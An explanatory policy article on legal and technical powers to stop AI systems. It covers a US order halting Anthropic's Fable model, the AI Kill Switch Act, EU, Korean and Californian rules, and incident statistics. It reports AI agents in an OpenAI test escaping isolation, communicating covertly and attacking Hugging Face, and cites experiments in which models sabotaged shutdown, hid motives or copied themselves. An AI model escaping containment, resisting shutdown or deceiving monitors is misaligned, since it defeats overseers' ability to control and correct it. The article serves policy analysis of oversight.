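Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could withdraw the models quickly, but it couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew them from everyone. An American hospital that had started using Fable would have lost it too.

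The department relied on export-control powers, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. It didn't publish the directive. A presidential order on AI signed a week earlier had not established who may halt a model.

The government cited a way to bypass Fable's safeguards as evidence but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic knew the model best but also had the most to lose from the stop. The government had the power to decide but didn't disclose most of its reasoning, and no AI law designated an independent body to judge the dispute.

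Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the method, and access returned in stages until Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. It ran about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

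Early reports, including one by Semafor, said the agents had tried to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scoring program worked.

Hugging Face didn't need permission to remove intruders from its own servers, but OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own test. During those days, a regulator with the power to order a shutdown wouldn't have known which company to send the order to.

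Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot". It also reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by failing to set up proper safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit may change how OpenAI runs its next test, but it came about four months after the attack.

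### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also studied less famous cases, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. That left 1,213 incidents, dating from 2003 to 2026.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
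| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical control built into the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and only 13% of the 241 stops came from a built-in control. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016 because of its racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

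It isn't always clear what counts as a stop. Perez excludes withdrawals made after the harm was complete. He therefore records no stop for a security robot that hit a child in a shopping mall, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

A case is also less likely to be reported, and so to enter the database, if somebody halts the system before it hurts anyone. The 80% is therefore not the general rate at which harmful AI goes unstopped.

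Perez classified the 972 incidents without a stop by what was missing. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put it in place. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a score that US courts used in bail and sentencing decisions, is an example of missing authority. Critics had documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

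Whether authority or technology was missing depended on the kind of harm. Authority was missing in 92% of the cases of economic harm and 83% of those involving information, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. For agents, a category in which Perez includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Giving officials the power to order a stop could therefore help with a biased score, but it would do little about a robot that nobody can halt in time. The law would first have to make companies build a control that can stop the robot.

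### How far to trust the count

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. Their classifications matched in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, 80% on what stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop was feasible.

Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, because "no stop" was by far the most common answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. At a kappa of 0.46, the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, so 80% is a moderate result.

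Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. Two models can make the same mistake, and there is no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology.

That choice also depends on a convention about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Perez told the models to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as lacking authority, because the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. But he also noted that platforms can't reliably screen such content before it appears, so someone else might classify many of these cases as lacking technology.

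This convention appears in both models' reasoning in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 belonged in the other category, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez reports a milder test that reclassifies only the 78 cases where the convention settled a disagreement between the models. In that test, the share falls to 68%. Reclassifying all 249 is an extreme assumption, since a platform can remove a deepfake once someone reports it. Still, the finding that law is the main gap depends heavily on this convention.

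The opposite finding for physical harm and agents is less sensitive to that rule, because most deepfakes fall into other categories. But it is based on fewer cases, and Perez didn't specify this comparison in advance.

### European and Korean stop rules

Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain binding stop requirements. Three of these, the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running.

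Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that supplies it, must build in a stop control for the overseer. Article 26(5) gives duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, a hospital must suspend use of a diagnostic tool and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. But the hospital can't inspect the model and has to rely on instructions the provider wrote.

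National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system and give it up to 15 working days to comply, but no public authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to the American order of June, but it concerns whether the model is on the market, not how to halt everything it is doing.

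The legal duty can also fall on a company that has little control over the system. If a hospital group puts its own name on a supplier's diagnostic tool, the group becomes the provider, even if the original supplier still runs the model. The supplier must give the group reasonable technical access, but mainly so the group can show that the tool complies with the Act.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later law, Regulation 2026/1744, revised the schedule for several of these duties. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 14 or 26 should check the amended dates first.

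A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could demand a stop from a company that has no means of carrying it out. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to build the function but doesn't require companies to build it.

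Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

None of the forty instruments covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on. A government would need some other law to halt a dangerous agent by shutting down a data centre. As of July 2026, Britain had no binding AI statute.

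### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give the US government the power it lacked in June. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A start-up that publishes a powerful model for free could fall outside them.

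A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would be useful in a case like Fable's, where the company might have disabled help with cyberattacks and left everything else running.

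The department could order a stop only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

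The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this by audit, inspection or other means.

Breaking the Act's ordinary rules could cost $2 million a day, and violating its emergency provisions, including a stop order, could cost $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, while one with $50 billion would take nearly seven years. For the largest companies, the threat of a court order may therefore matter more than the fines.

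A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The department then has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no such appeal to a hospital or shop that depends on the model. As Perez notes, the bill also sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting.

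### Would the bill have covered the summer's incidents?

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order, but its text makes this doubtful.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. The Next Web reports that the OpenAI models escaped during an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left that environment and reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

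Without the exemption, a company that provoked a model into hiding something from a monitor would have to report its own successful test as an incident, and might test less. Limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep this benefit and still require companies to report an attack on another company.

The June order also doesn't fit well under the bill. The government was worried about what people might do with Fable after getting around its safeguards. In that case, the user is giving the model a bad goal, rather than the model pursuing its own. The department might still call this a loss of control, since the definition mentions models that disobey their developer in high-stakes settings, but a court might disagree. The bill would allow an order after an incident, whereas the government acted in June to prevent one, and nobody had shown any deaths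 or damage.

H.R. 9917 went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. It had not become law by early October, when Perez finished his survey.

### The Senate and California

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because a study could cause more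 delay.

The objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate never voted on the bill itself. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's three AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. He returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order didn't require any company to install a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains.

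UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a recommendation to let the state order an emergency shutdown. The table compares this proposal with the House bill.

| | House bill | California proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| What officials may order | Action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
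| The company's challenge | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; no automatic pause | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction; the order applies meanwhile |
| When the order ends | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's version would let officials act before anyone is hurt, so the quality of their evidence matters more. Much of that evidence would come from auditors whom AI companies now hire. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel suggested the state consider assigning auditors itself.

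The recommendations aren't binding. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. The state has no such power until they pass one.

### Objections to a public stop power

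A government could use the power against a company it dislikes, or shut down a chatbot that criticises it shortly before an election. Supporters can answer that without a statute, officials use a law meant for something else and don't publish their order, as happened in June. Perez would require every order to state its reasons, expire after a short time unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify what must happen before a restart. The House bill requires a report to Congress but none of these.

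An expiry date is probably the best of these protections, because it means officials have to justify the stop again even if the company can't get a quick hearing. It still wouldn't help if the order came three days before the vote. Kennedy's bill avoids the problem by leaving the switch with the company, but then the people who earn money from the model also judge whether it is dangerous.

A stop switch is also a target for attackers. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez wants checks outside the agent on both who sent a stop command and whether that person has authority for that particular stop. A company's staff can confirm an official's order by telephone, but the danger is greater if machines obey automatically. The House bill doesn't specify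 how to authenticate an order.

Other services may depend on the model that officials stop. If a hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, a shutdown meant to protect the public could delay treatment. The House bill would have the department consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of back-up systems. Perez goes further and would oblige hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running without AI, for example enough to sort emergency patients or authorise payments. This would cost money because staff have to practise a method they rarely use, but they can't learn it after the order arrives. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down in June, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

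Critics also worry that a legally required switch will make people feel safe even though it doesn't work. Semafor points out that models have tried to disable switches, hide their motives and copy themselves elsewhere. Perez cites a set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Another benchmark, which used realistic and harmless situations, found resistance in about 16%.

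The usual reply is to put the controls outside the model, where its output can't change them. That helps only if someone tests the controls. The House bill provides for verification after an order, when a failure would already be an emergency. California's panel wants developers to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down. Neither approach can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

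Perez therefore plans for stops that fail. He proposes that banks hold certain transfers before they become final, that deleted files stay recoverable for a time, and that essential records be stored where an agent can't reach them. These measures would limit the damage from a late stop, whether the machine or the officials caused the delay.

### What the affected person can do

Most powers to order a stop belong to officials, companies or overseers. Under the EU's AI Act, a person who believes a system has broken the rules can complain to an authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. People also have rights to explanations and reviews of decisions about them, but using those rights doesn't stop the system.

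Perez agrees that someone refused a loan usually needs a new decision, not the power to halt the bank's software for everyone. His argument is stronger for physical equipment. He would require a clearly marked manual control on any equipment that an agent operates, so that anyone present could stop it safely without a password or training.

Users of companion chatbots may also need to stop them at once. Since 2025, twelve US states have passed laws requiring operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None of these laws requires the chatbot to end a conversation. California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have silenced a chatbot after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator working for the operator had reviewed the exchange.

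A Chinese regulation in force since July 2026 gives users more control by requiring providers of humanlike chatbot services to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Perez doesn't count this rule as a stop requirement because the system keeps running for everyone else, but stopping the service for one person is enough when that person only wants to leave.
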